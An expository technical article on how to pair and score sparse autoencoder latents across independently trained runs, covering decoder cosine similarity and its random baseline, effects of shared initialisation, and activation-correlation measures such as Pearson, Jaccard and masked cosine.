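# Metrics for Matching Sparse Autoencoder Latents Across Independent Training Runs

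## Why latents from two training runs have to be paired

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model, to split those activations into parts that people can interpret. The units of an SAE are usually called latents. Training starts from random weights, so a second SAE trained on the same activations from different starting weights will have its latents in a different order, and some of them may have no counterpart in the first. To measure how far the two SAEs agree, one has to pair the latents of one with those of the other, score how similar each pair is, and combine the scores into one number. Metrics for matching latents do this in different ways and can give very different numbers for the same two SAEs.

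Interpretability researchers adopted SAEs because a language model's neurons are poor units of analysis. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One explanation is that the model stores more concepts than it has neurons and gives each concept its own direction in activation space, so each neuron helps represent many concepts. Training an SAE is a way to search for those directions.

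### What a sparse autoencoder computes

While a language model processes a text, each layer holds one vector of numbers for every token (a word or a piece of a word). Call such an activation vector $x$ and its length $m$. An SAE with $n$ latents turns $x$ into $n$ activations $z$, most of them zero, and rebuilds an approximation $\hat{x}$ from them:

$$z = \sigma\big(E(x - c) + b\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = Dz + c = c + \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\, d_i$$

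The encoder matrix $E$ has one row per latent, the encoder vector $e_i$, and the decoder matrix $D$ has one column per latent, the decoder vector $d_i$. The dot product of $e_i$ with the centred input $x - c$, plus a bias $b_i$, determines whether latent $i$ is active. When it is active, it adds a multiple of $d_i$ to the reconstruction. If only latents 40 and 512 are active on some token, with activations 2.0 and 0.5, the reconstruction is $c + 2.0\,d_{40} + 0.5\,d_{512}$. The set of all $n$ decoder vectors is the dictionary, and $n$ is usually larger than the input dimension $m$. For example, Bricken and colleagues concentrate on a dictionary of 4,096 vectors for a layer of 512 neurons. Superscripts mark the run, so $d_i^A$ is decoder vector $i$ of run A and $d_j^B$ is decoder vector $j$ of run B.

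The function $\sigma$ makes the activations sparse, and two versions of it matter most. In the older design $\sigma$ is a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones alone. Training then minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i ,$$

where the second term, the L1 penalty, pushes activations towards zero. How many latents end up active depends on $\lambda$, which takes some tuning. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, instead use TopK, a function that keeps the $k$ largest values and zeroes the rest. That fixes the number of active latents directly, and the loss needs only its first term. They trained an SAE of this kind with 16 million latents on activations of GPT-4.

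Many papers call latents "features", but Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, use "feature" only for the concept that a latent may represent. This distinction is useful when comparing two runs, because each run has its own latents, but a latent from each may represent the same feature.

### Why latent 512 has no fixed counterpart

The reconstruction is a sum, so it does not depend on the order of the latents. If latents 7 and 512 of a trained SAE swap encoder vectors, biases and decoder vectors, every input still produces the same $\hat{x}$. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, write this out for an arbitrary permutation and use it to sort the latents of a finished SAE by importance, so that they can remove the least important ones. ReLU acts on each latent separately,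 TopK selects by size regardless of position, and the L1 penalty is also a sum, so the training loss is identical for all $n!$ orderings of $n$ latents.

The random initial weights determine each latent's position. Suppose two runs with different seeds learned exactly the same $n$ latents. Since all latents start from the same random distribution and the training rule is the same for all of them, the counterpart of latent 512 in run A is equally likely to be at any of the $n$ positions in run B. On average, only one latent would have the same index in both runs, however large the dictionary. Someone who compared the two SAEs index by index would wrongly conclude that they had almost nothing in common.

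All this assumes that the seeds differ. Paulo and Belrose mention an earlier study that aligned latents between SAEs on neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, with encouraging results. They learned from the team behind those SAEs that all of them had started from the same seed, and they suspect that the good results depend on the shared seed. In their own experiments, the SAEs are trained on the same data in the same order, and only the initial weights change.

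ReLU latents can also be rescaled. If $e_i$ and $b_i$ are multiplied by a positive number $s$ and $d_i$ is divided by $s$, the activation $z_i$ grows by the factor $s$ and the product $z_i d_i$ is unchanged. When the loss includes an L1 penalty, training can therefore lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by shrinking a latent's activations and lengthening its decoder vector. The usual remedy is to hold decoder vectors at length one. The training recipe of *Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, resets them to that length after every batch for this reason. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives another remedy, which is to also penalise the squared length of each decoder vector. Every latent then has a single best scale, and an optimal solution uses it.

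Rescaling a single latent can change a TopK SAE's reconstruction. Suppose $k = 1$ and two latents have activations of 3 and 2 before the selection, so only the first is kept. Doubling the second latent's encoder vector raises its activation to 4, so it is selected instead, and the reconstruction changes even if its decoder vector is halved to compensate. Permuting latents leaves the reconstruction unchanged in both TopK and ReLU SAEs, but rescaling them independently does so only in ReLU SAEs.

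A perfect match between two runs therefore has to ignore order and scale. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the definition: for some permutation $\pi$ and some non-zero numbers $\lambda_i$,

$$d_i^A = \lambda_i\, d_{\pi(i)}^B \quad \text{for every } i .$$

With decoder vectors of length one, $\lambda_i$ can only be $1$ or $-1$. Allowing $-1$ makes the definition slightly broader than the symmetry that motivates it, because activations are never negative and a latent with a flipped decoder vector pushes the reconstruction in the opposite direction. The definition also doesn't constrain the encoder, so two runs could satisfy it exactly and still have latents that are active on different tokens.

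The symmetries provide an easy test for any matching procedure. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, a study of SAEs on image models, Li (2026) takes a trained SAE, shuffles its latents, divides each decoder vector by a positive factor, and multiplies the corresponding encoder vector and bias by the same factor. The copy computes the same function as the original, so a sound procedure has to recover the shuffle. Comparing decoder vectors by raw dot product could fail, because a long vector can have a large dot product even with vectors that point in a different direction.

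### Matching units before sparse autoencoders

Any network with interchangeable hidden units poses the same problem, and researchers were aligning such networks well before SAEs came into use. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers with the same architecture, a variant of AlexNet, from different random initialisations. All four reached nearly the same accuracy, between 58.65% and 58.84%, but they could have done so with different internal units. To compare the units, Li and colleagues recorded every unit's activations over a validation set of images and computed the correlation between each unit of one network and each unit in the same layer of another. They chose correlation because it does not depend on the scale of a unit's activations.

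They then paired the units in two ways. One method gave each unit its most correlated partner and let several units share a partner. The other required one-to-one pairs and maximised the total correlation. In the first layer, which had 96 units, each unit's highest correlation ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3. The team interpreted this as a shared core plus some units that only one network had learned. Both methods gave most units the same partner. Where they differed, the one-to-one partner was often much less correlated. The team guessed that this happens when, for example, one network has six face units and the other has five, so a one-to-one pairing leaves the sixth with a nearly unrelated partner. When they used mutual information, which also captures non-linear dependence, instead of correlation, seven of the eight best first-layer pairs stayed the same.

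Two SAEs trained on the same model read from and write to the same space, so one can compare $d_i^A$ with $d_j^B$ directly. This was not possible for those classifiers, because the hidden layers of two independently trained networks are different spaces. A direction in one has no meaning in the other, so the natural comparison is between activations on common inputs. Bricken and colleagues had the same problem when they compared SAEs from two separately trained transformers, so they used the correlation of activations instead.

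### The four choices

Every matching method starts by representing each latent by its decoder vector, its encoder vector, or its activations over a fixed set of tokens or images. The encoder and decoder vectors of one latent can point in quite different directions. Neel Nanda found a median cosine of only 0.5 between them in a replication published in the comments on the paper by Bricken and colleagues. A similarity measure, normally cosine for vectors and correlation for activations, then compares each latent of run A with each latent of run B, giving an $n \times n$ matrix $S$ with entries $s_{ij}$. A pairing rule then selects pairs from this matrix. Nearest-neighbour pairing takes the largest entry in each row and allows repeats, while one-to-one matching, usually by the Hungarian algorithm, maximises the total similarity over pairs without repeats. The last step reduces the $n$ paired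 similarities to one number, such as their mean or the share above a threshold, which most authors set at 0.7.

A made-up case with three latents in each run shows how much the last two choices can do on their own:

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 0.95 & 0.20 & 0.10 \\ 0.80 & 0.30 & 0.15 \\ 0.10 & 0.25 & 0.60 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rows are latents of run A and the columns are latents of run B. Nearest-neighbour pairing matches A's first two latents to the same latent, B's first. The three similarities are 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, so the mean is 0.78 and two of the three latents pass 0.7. One-to-one matching can use B's first latent only once. The matching with the highest total similarity pairs it with A's first latent and leaves A's second with a similarity of 0.30, which lowers the mean to 0.62 and the share of latents that pass 0.7 to one in three.

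For real dictionaries, *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three figures for each pair of runs: the mean of the row maxima, the share of row maxima above 0.7, and a stricter share that requires the encoder and decoder matchings to agree. The paper introduces Hungarian matching first, but its formulas for the row maxima don't use it. The measured similarity also depends on what is used to represent a latent. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) pairs the latents of ReLU SAEs on an image model by their decoder vectors and finds a mean cosine of 0.525 between the matched vectors. For the same pairs, the cosine between activation footprints over 50,000 images is 0.595, and the correlation between activations is 0.417. Pairing by footprints instead changes these three numbers only slightly, to 0.496, 0.615 and 0.416.

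Some studies compare more than two runs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) counts, for each latent in an anchor run, how many other runs contain any latent with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 to it, without pairing latents. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) labels a latent stable if it reaches that threshold in every other run and unstable if it reaches it in none, and leaves the rest unlabelled.

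| Work | What stands for a latent | Similarity | How pairs arise | Resulting figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | activations on fixed data | correlation | nearest neighbour | median |
| Paulo and Belrose | encoder and decoder vectors, separately | cosine | one-to-one, once for each | share of latents with the same partner both times, at 0.7 or more |
| Song and colleagues | decoder vector | absolute cosine | one-to-one | mean |
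| *Beyond SAEs* | decoder vector, or activation footprint | cosine | one-to-one | mean |
| *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* | decoder vector | cosine | any latent at 0.7 or more | share of further runs, for each latent |
| *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* | decoder vector | cosine | nearest neighbour | share of latents that are stable |

### What the figure is for

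One reason to match latents is that a reliable match lets researchers reuse an explanation from one run in the next. Working out what a latent responds to takes effort, by hand or with another language model, and Song and colleagues point out that without matching, this work has to be repeated for each new SAE.

The more ambitious use of pairing is to judge whether a latent reflects the model or only the training run that produced it. Bricken and colleagues treat a feature's recurrence across runs as evidence that it is "real", or at least reproducible. Recurrence may show only that it is reproducible, because the two runs share a training method, and a quirk of that method could produce the same latent twice. Non-recurrence also matters when a researcher edits a model by removing one latent's contribution. As Li notes, the researcher assumes that the latent belongs to the model, so that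 an SAE trained from another seed would contain a latent whose removal has the same effect.

Paulo and Belrose drew attention to the question in January 2025, in the first version of their study. They found that only 30% of features were shared between seeds, under the strict rule in the table, for SAEs with 131,000 latents on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B. They concluded that an SAE's features are a useful way of dividing up activation space rather than a list of what the model uses. Song and colleagues wrongly cite the 30% figure as the overlap of "Standard SAEs", their name for the ReLU design, but the Llama SAEs were TopK. Paulo and Belrose found ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty to be more stable than TopK SAEs.

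*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), the published version of *Position*, argues that papers should routinely report consistency between runs alongside reconstruction and sparsity, and it reports a consistency of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs. This figure is not directly comparable with the 30%, because it is the mean absolute cosine of decoder vectors after one-to-one matching, measured on different SAEs. A mean of 0.80 guarantees only that a third of the pairs reach 0.7, since every pair could be at 0.80, or a third could be at 1.0 and the rest just below 0.7. Paulo and Belrose's rule could also reject some of the pairs that reach 0.7, because it requires the encoder vectors to agree as well.

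## Cosine similarity between decoder vectors and its random baseline

Most comparisons of two runs start from the decoder vectors. When these have length one, the cosine between latent $i$ of run A and latent $j$ of run B is a plain dot product,

$$s_{ij} = \cos(d_i^A, d_j^B) = d_i^A \cdot d_j^B ,$$

and a single matrix product, $S = (D^A)^\top D^B$, gives all of them at once. If training left the vectors at other lengths, one divides each by its length first, as *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* does. With 16,384 latents per run, the matrix holds 268 million cosines, about a gigabyte of numbers. For the 131,000-latent SAEs that Paulo and Belrose trained on Llama 3 8B it holds 17 billion, so a program has to work through the matrix a block of rows at a time.

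Comparing decoder vectors requires only the SAEs' weights. Researchers don't have to run the language model or choose texts to run it on, and two researchers with the same pair of SAEs will get the same matrix of cosine similarities. Researchers also steer language models by adding a multiple of one latent's decoder vector to the model's activations while it writes, $x \leftarrow x + \alpha\, d_i$. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* does this with $\alpha = 5$. Two latents whose decoder vectors have a cosine near 1 will push the model in nearly the same direction. Where the true directions are known, decoder vectors can be compared with them directly. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) trains SAEs on a transformer layer with 8,192 neurons, eight of which are active at a time, and compares the SAE's vectors with the vector that each neuron adds to the model's activations.

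Two latents with identical decoder vectors can still be active on different tokens. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, argues that evaluations based on decoder cosine conflate a claim about the decoder's geometry with a claim about the encoder's behaviour. Correlating the latents' activations tests this behaviour directly, but requires data.

### Signed and absolute cosine

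Papers differ in how they treat negative cosines. Paulo and Belrose, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* and *Sparse Transformer* keep the sign, so only vectors that point the same way can match. Song and colleagues and the weight-regularization study take the absolute value, so a cosine of $-0.9$ counts the same as $0.9$.

Signed cosine similarity suits SAEs because a latent can only add its decoder vector to the reconstruction, never subtract it. Suppose run A has a latent for rising prices, and run B has one for rising prices (cosine 0.75 with A's latent) and one for falling prices (cosine $-0.85$). Matching by signed cosine correctly pairs the two rising-price latents, whereas matching by absolute cosine pairs A's latent with the falling-price latent and gives that pair a higher similarity, 0.85.

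Taking the absolute value makes sense for methods whose coefficients can take either sign, such as principal component analysis, where $d$ and $-d$ describe the same component. In an SAE, the sign of a decoder vector isn't arbitrary. Taking the absolute value probably changes little for latents with a close counterpart, since their highest positive similarity will usually exceed the magnitude of any negative one. It matters more for latents without a good match, because it doubles the number of directions they are compared against.

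### What two random dictionaries score

Two unrelated dictionaries score above zero because the metric pairs each latent in run A with the most similar of $n$ candidates, and among enough candidates, one will point in roughly the same direction by chance.

To see how far luck goes, take a unit vector $u$ and a random unit vector $v$ in $m$ dimensions. Rotate the space so that $u$ lies along the first axis. The cosine is then the first coordinate of $v$. The squares of the $m$ coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so each square averages $1/m$. The cosine therefore has mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{m}$, which is 0.036 for $m = 768$. For large $m$ its distribution is close to normal, so the chance of exceeding some value $t$ is at most about

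$$P(\cos > t) \approx e^{-m t^2 / 2}.$$

Among $n$ random candidates, the expected number above $t$ is then at most about $n\, e^{-mt^2/2}$. This falls to one when

$$t^* = \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln n}{m}},$$

and the largest cosine lies near that point. For $m = 768$ and $n = 16{,}384$, $\ln n$ is 9.70 and $t^*$ is $\sqrt{19.4/768}$, or 0.16. Every latent in run A faces the same odds, so 0.16 is also roughly what two random dictionaries get on the most common summary, the mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS), which averages the largest entry of each row of $S$.

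The mean absolute cosine between two random unit vectors is $\sqrt{2/(\pi m)}$, which the weight-regularization study gives as 0.035 for $m = 512$. This is the right baseline for the average over all pairs of latents, which the study uses to measure how nearly orthogonal the vectors of one dictionary are. It is far too low for a mean of row maxima, because each maximum is the best of many pairs. For that mean, the earlier formula for maxima gives a baseline of 0.19 with 16,384 latents in the same 512 dimensions.

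The number of latents has little effect on the baseline, because the baseline grows only with the square root of its logarithm. In 768 dimensions, going from 16 thousand latents to 16 million would raise it only from 0.16 to about 0.21. In the weight-regularization study, runs with 16,384 live latents each on Pythia-70M, from the Pythia family of open language models, had a mean maximum cosine of at most 0.32. A penalty on the weights killed about nine tenths of the latents and raised the mean maximum cosine to roughly 0.7. With fewer latents, the chance level fell slightly, from about 0.18 to 0.16, so chance cannot account for any of the rise.

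For realistic sizes the formula is somewhat too high. It rests on an upper bound that overstates the chance of a large cosine about tenfold. Because of the logarithm, that costs only 10 to 15% in the final figure, as a calculation with the exact distribution of the cosine shows:

| Dimension $m$ | Latents $n$ | $\sqrt{2 \ln n / m}$ | Closer value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2,048 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 768 | 2,048 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
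| 768 | 16,384 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 768 | 32,768 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 2,304 | 65,536 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The formula fails altogether in very low dimensions. For 16,384 vectors in 16 dimensions, it gives 1.1, but a cosine cannot exceed 1. For absolute cosines, $2n$ replaces $n$ in the formula, which raises the baseline slightly. One-to-one matching lowers the baseline a little, since some latents' best partners are matched to other latents.

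The more serious weakness is the assumption that random dictionaries spread evenly over all $m$ dimensions. Language model activations vary much more along some directions than others, and trained decoder vectors may concentrate in those directions. If they effectively occupy only $r$ dimensions, the chance level is closer to $\sqrt{2 \ln n / r}$, which can be much higher.

This could matter for the pairs that Paulo and Belrose regard as unrelated. In a blog post about the same work, their research group, EleutherAI, gives average similarities for two SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M, whose activations have 768 dimensions. Latents that got the same partner from the encoder and decoder matchings averaged 0.72, and the others averaged 0.33, more than twice the chance level of 0.15. Random vectors would reach 0.33 only if they were confined to fewer than 200 dimensions. Either the pairs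 in the second group are weakly related or both SAEs' decoder vectors are concentrated in a small part of the space, and cosine similarity cannot distinguish these explanations.

### Scores measured against the baseline

A mean cosine is hard to interpret without the chance level for its $m$ and $n$. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* therefore compares each stability score with the score of random dictionaries on the same metric. It also treats the pairwise scores from several seeds as dependent because the pairs share runs. With three runs, for example, each run appears in two of the three pairs.

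Its main finding concerns SAEs trained with limited compute on a stored set of activations. Their reconstruction error could look as if it had converged while the similarity of their decoder vectors was still within 1.5% of the random baseline. For 16,384 latents in 768 dimensions, that would mean a score of about 0.145 where chance gives 0.143. By reconstruction alone, those SAEs would have passed for finished. Longer training raised the agreement between decoders, but agreement in activations and in function lagged behind. (The same abstract also appears under the title *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, so the two titles should not count as independent confirmation.)

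Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* tracks the same gap over training. On a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113, with 128-dimensional activations, the reconstruction loss levelled off by epoch 20. The MMCS between the decoders of TopK SAEs kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and settled at 0.73, which is 2.44 times the random baseline. Liu derives that baseline from the distribution of the largest of many random inner products, and its predictions are within 0.03% of simulated values for dimensions from 128 to 1,024. The simple square-root formula is much less accurate. Dividing 0.73 by 2.44 gives a baseline of 0.30, which fits the value for 2,048 latents in the table above, where the simple formula gives 0.35.

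Liu also varied the size of the dictionary for SAEs on layer 21 of Pythia-410M, from 1.3 to 10 times the effective rank of the activations, which is roughly the number of dimensions they use. Some sizes had seemed too large for stable dictionaries, but with enough training all of them reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random baseline. Comparing dictionary sizes at a fixed training length may therefore partly measure how far each SAE has progressed in training. Paulo and Belrose also found that longer training increased the overlap between seeds in their Pythia-160M SAEs.

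Ratios to the random baseline are not comparable between dictionaries with different baselines, because no cosine exceeds 1 and the highest possible ratio is therefore one divided by the baseline. In 128 dimensions, with a baseline of 0.30, identical dictionaries would score only 3.3 times random. In the 1,024 dimensions of Pythia-410M, 4,096 latents would have a baseline of about 0.11 and a ceiling near nine, and a ratio of 4.5 would correspond to an MMCS of about 0.5. The Pythia-410M dictionaries would then agree less than the modular-arithmetic ones, even though they score 4.5 times random and the modular-arithmetic ones score 2.44. A fairer way to remove the baseline $s_0$ from a score $s$ is $(s - s_0)/(1 - s_0)$, which is zero for random dictionaries and one for identical ones. It gives 0.61 for the arithmetic transformer and about 0.45 for the Pythia example.

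A high score may not last, even when it is compared with a correct baseline. Many training recipes resample latents that have stopped activating by giving them new weights. In Liu's experiments, MMCS rose to 0.888 at epoch 10 with resampling, then fell below the level of SAEs trained without it. Liu calls the temporary agreement a phantom consistency that comes from the training dynamics. One possible mechanism is that both runs reset their dead latents towards the same badly reconstructed inputs, which would make the decoders similar before either had learned much.

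The starting value of a score is worth reporting for the same reason. *Aligned Training* (2026), which proposes a training method meant to make runs agree more, tracks the MMCS between two seeds for SAEs with 65,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The new method has a higher MMCS than the standard one throughout, and the paper takes the early gap as evidence that the effect is not merely an artefact of initialisation. However, an effect of the initial weights would also appear early. A better check would be to compare both methods at step zero with the chance level, about 0.09 for that model's 2,304 dimensions.

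### The claim that decoder matching saturates

Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery*, a study of when SAE latents settle on what they represent, rejects decoder matching. Yang trained an SAE with 2,048 latents on the 768-dimensional activations of layer 6 of Pythia-160M and matched the decoder vectors of successive checkpoints one to one. The average matched cosine between neighbouring checkpoints was never below 0.984. Between the random initial decoder and the final one it was already 0.895, which leaves very little room for the metric to reflect learning. Yang concludes that it would be near 1 even for SAEs whose latents are unrelated.

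Yang gives two explanations. The first is that the matches arise by chance, since when there are many more latents than dimensions, two sets of random unit vectors can supposedly be paired almost perfectly. With so many vectors, each one has a close match in the other set. The second is that decoder vectors hardly move during training.

Chance cannot explain a cosine of 0.895. For 2,048 latents in 768 dimensions, the formula gives a random baseline of 0.14 and the closer calculation gives 0.12, and one-to-one matching can only lower these values. The final decoder is not random, but the derivation needs only one of the two sets to be random and independent of the other. It would take more than $10^{270}$ random vectors for the best of them to typically reach a cosine of 0.895 with a given direction. Yang's SAE has only 2.7 latents per dimension, and a much larger number would barely raise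 the baseline, which depends on the logarithm of the number of latents.

So the decoder must have stayed near its starting point. The initial and final decoders are not independent, since training started from the initial one, and a cosine of 0.895 means that a vector turned by only about 26 degrees. Yang links this to the training recipe, which resets decoder vectors to length one about every 200 steps and makes only small gradient updates in between. Resetting the length doesn't change a vector's direction, so the vectors must stay close to where they began because the updates are small.

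This changes what the number means for a comparison of seeds. Write a final decoder vector as

$$d = c\,u + \sqrt{1 - c^2}\; r ,$$

where $u$ is its initial direction, $r$ is a unit vector at right angles to $u$ that stands for whatever training added, and $c$ is the cosine to the start. With $c = 0.895$, $c^2$ is 0.80. Now take two runs with different seeds. Their initial directions are independent, so the terms that involve them are small, and the cosine between two final vectors is about $(1 - c^2)\, r^A \cdot r^B$. Even if both runs had added exactly the same direction, that would be 0.20, plus a little for chance. Decoders that barely move therefore make independent runs look *less* alike. The saturation that Yang describes arises when one compares a run with its own past.

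*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes SAEs whose decoders stay frozen at their random initial values, and others whose decoder vectors must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their initial values. These baselines came close to fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents predict a label (0.69 against 0.72), and on causal editing of the model (0.73 against 0.72). The decoder cosine similarity between two SAEs with frozen decoders would be exactly at the random baseline if their seeds differed, and 1.0 if they shared a seed. Neither score would depend on the language model, yet both SAEs might pass the usual tests of quality.

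Part of Yang's objection still holds. In the same experiments, for a TopK SAE, matching latents by their activations on 50,000 tokens gave a similarity of only 0.13 between the start and end of training. The latents became active on quite different tokens while their decoder vectors hardly changed direction. Yang infers that a latent is defined by the tokens it is active on rather than by the direction it adds. Even if that inference goes too far, the result supports Bal's point that a high decoder cosine can accompany very different activations.

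### Why a shared starting point inflates the score

The same decomposition shows what happens when two SAEs start from the same random weights. Latent 512 in one run and latent 512 in the other now share $u$, so their cosine is

$$c^2 + (1 - c^2)\; r^A \cdot r^B .$$

If each decoder vector keeps a cosine of $c = 0.895$ to its initialization, the first term alone is 0.80. The two SAEs could then have learned unrelated features from unrelated activations, and their latents would still on average pass the usual threshold of 0.7. The shared initialization is enough to pass that threshold whenever $c$ is above about 0.84, but it contributes only 0.25 at $c = 0.5$. The score of two runs with a common seed is therefore hard to interpret without measuring $c$.

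*Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2025) matches latents between different layers of one model to study how features persist as a text passes through the network. It uses Gemma Scope, Google's collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. The method looks for the one-to-one pairing that minimises the squared distance between the weights of paired latents. For unit vectors, this is the same as maximising total cosine similarity, because $\lVert a - b\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos(a,b)$. Each latent in these SAEs is active only above a learned threshold, and the method first multiplies each decoder vector by its latent's threshold to account for the scale of the activations. Matching on decoder vectors alone did about as well as using both encoder and decoder weights, while matching on encoder vectors alone did poorly.

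Paulo and Belrose's suspicion about a shared seed applies to this study. If decoder vectors keep much of their initial direction, SAEs on neighbouring layers will match partly because they started with the same weights.

If directions inherited from initialisation had dominated, latent 512 on one layer should have resembled latent 512 on the next, with no reordering needed. But when Balagansky and colleagues paired latents by index, they found high distances for all the weights. They also had a language model compare written descriptions of the paired latents. Pairs with a small distance between their weights tended to be judged "same", which initialisation would not obviously produce. Almost no pairs in roughly the first ten layers were judged "same", which the team attributes to differences in how many latents are active there.

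The result may still partly reflect shared initialization, which could bias latents towards related features without keeping them aligned by index. Neighbouring layers also have related activations regardless of initialization, because each transformer layer adds to the previous layer's output. Retraining the SAE for one layer with a new seed and matching again would separate these influences.

Runs can share a starting point even when their seeds differ. 菊谷, 北田 and 原, in *MLPの重みを反映したSparse Autoencoderの初期化手法の提案*, propose initialising SAEs from the decoder weights of the language model's feedforward layer, and they report that this makes training more stable. Two SAEs initialised with the same weights from the same model share those initial directions, so some of their agreement exists before training. That agreement may be worth having, because the directions come from the model, but the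 random baseline no longer describes what two such runs would score without learning anything.

Warm starts raise the same difficulty. To track how features change during fine-tuning, researchers often train an SAE at each checkpoint, starting from the previous SAE. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, the data release for an anonymous paper, retrains the first SAE with the same recipe on activations from the unchanged model, so any movement of its latents comes from the retraining alone. For dictionaries with a common ancestor, this is a more informative baseline than random vectors. Tied initialisation sets an SAE's decoder equal to the transpose of its own encoder, so two runs with different seeds still begin from independent directions. In the weight-regularization study, SAEs on images of handwritten digits had a mean maximum cosine of 0.48 across seeds with tied initialisation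 and decoder vectors held at length one, against 0.24 without tied initialisation. Chance for 1,568 latents in 784 dimensions is about 0.13. Since the seeds differed, inherited directions cannot explain the increase.

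## Correlation between latent activations

Comparing decoder vectors leaves open whether two latents respond to the same tokens. To find out, one runs both SAEs on the same data and correlates their activations. Write $u_t$ for the activation of latent $i$ of run A on token $t$, and $v_t$ for that of latent $j$ of run B. Over $T$ tokens, their Pearson correlation is

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}(u_t-\bar u)(v_t-\bar v)}{\sigma_u\,\sigma_v},$$

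where $\bar u$ and $\bar v$ are the means and $\sigma_u$ and $\sigma_v$ the standard deviations. The correlation is 1 if $v$ rises and falls in exact proportion to $u$, and close to 0 if the two are unrelated. Because the formula divides by the standard deviations, the scale of each latent drops out, so a ReLU latent with a shorter encoder vector and a longer decoder vector gets the same score as the original.

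### Accumulating the matrix in one pass

The formula seems to require two passes over the text, one to find the means and another to sum the products. Multiplying out the brackets makes one pass enough:

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{T\,P_{ij} - S_u S_v}{\sqrt{(T\,Q_u - S_u^2)(T\,Q_v - S_v^2)}}.$$

Here $S_u = \sum_t u_t$ is the sum of a latent's activations, $Q_u = \sum_t u_t^2$ is the sum of their squares, and $P_{ij} = \sum_t u_t v_t$ is the sum of products for the pair. A program runs the language model once, feeds each activation vector to both encoders, and adds each batch's contribution to these sums. If a batch's latent activations form matrices $Z^A$ and $Z^B$ with one row per token, the batch adds $(Z^A)^\top Z^B$ to the matrix $P$.

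The sums $S$ and $Q$ take $4n$ numbers, but $P$ takes $n^2$. For 16,384 latents per run, $P$ takes about a gigabyte in single precision, the same as the matrix of decoder cosines. For 131,072 latents it takes 69 gigabytes. A program can compute decoder cosines from the weights one block of rows at a time. Computing $P$ in blocks requires the activations for each block, so the program must either store them or repeat the pass. If it stores only the non-zero activations, with 64 active latents per token and eight bytes per index-value pair, a million tokens take about half a gigabyte per run, whereas a full table for 24,576 latents takes 98 gigabytes.

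A latent that never fires on the sample has zero variance, so its correlation with anything is zero divided by zero. The program has to drop such latents or score them as zero, and the average correlation depends on this choice.

### Magnitudes, firing patterns and footprints

Some comparisons ignore how strongly a latent fires and keep only whether it does. Suppose two latents each fire on 100 of 1,000,000 tokens and coincide on 80. With activations set to 1 or 0, the correlation is

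$$\frac{10^6 \cdot 80 - 100 \cdot 100}{100 \cdot (10^6 - 100)} = 0.79998,$$

or 0.80. The Jaccard overlap, which is the number of tokens on which both fire divided by the number on which at least one does, is $80/120 = 0.67$. The pair therefore passes a cut-off of 0.7 on correlation and fails the same cut-off on Jaccard, although the 80 shared tokens are the same. For two rare latents that fire equally often, a correlation of $\rho$ corresponds to a Jaccard overlap of $\rho/(2-\rho)$, so the Jaccard equivalent of 0.7 is 0.54.

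The gap widens when one latent fires more often than the other. If a latent's 100 tokens all lie among the 400 on which another fires, the correlation is 0.50 and the Jaccard overlap is 0.25. Even with perfect nesting like this, the correlation falls below 0.7 once the broader latent fires more than about twice as often as the narrower one. This matters for SAEs because a broad latent in one run often corresponds to several narrower ones in another. To find such related latents, Bricken and colleagues used a masked cosine. They computed the cosine between two latents' activations on only the tokens where one of them fires, repeated this for the tokens where the other fires, and took the larger value, which is 1 in the nested case. They linked latents in a graph when this value exceeded roughly 0.4. They chose that cutoff to keep the graph readable, so it does not establish a threshold for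 calling two latents the same.

| Pair of latents | Pearson correlation | Jaccard | Masked cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens each, 80 shared | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 100 tokens, all among the other's 400 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Same 400 tokens, one latent twice as strong on 100 of them | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

In the table's first two rows every activation is 1. The last row shows a difference in magnitude alone, and an argument by Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, explains how it could arise between runs. Take a parent feature with direction $a_1$ and a child feature with direction $a_2$ that is active only when the parent is, as "dog" implies "pet". For any $\lambda \ge 0$,

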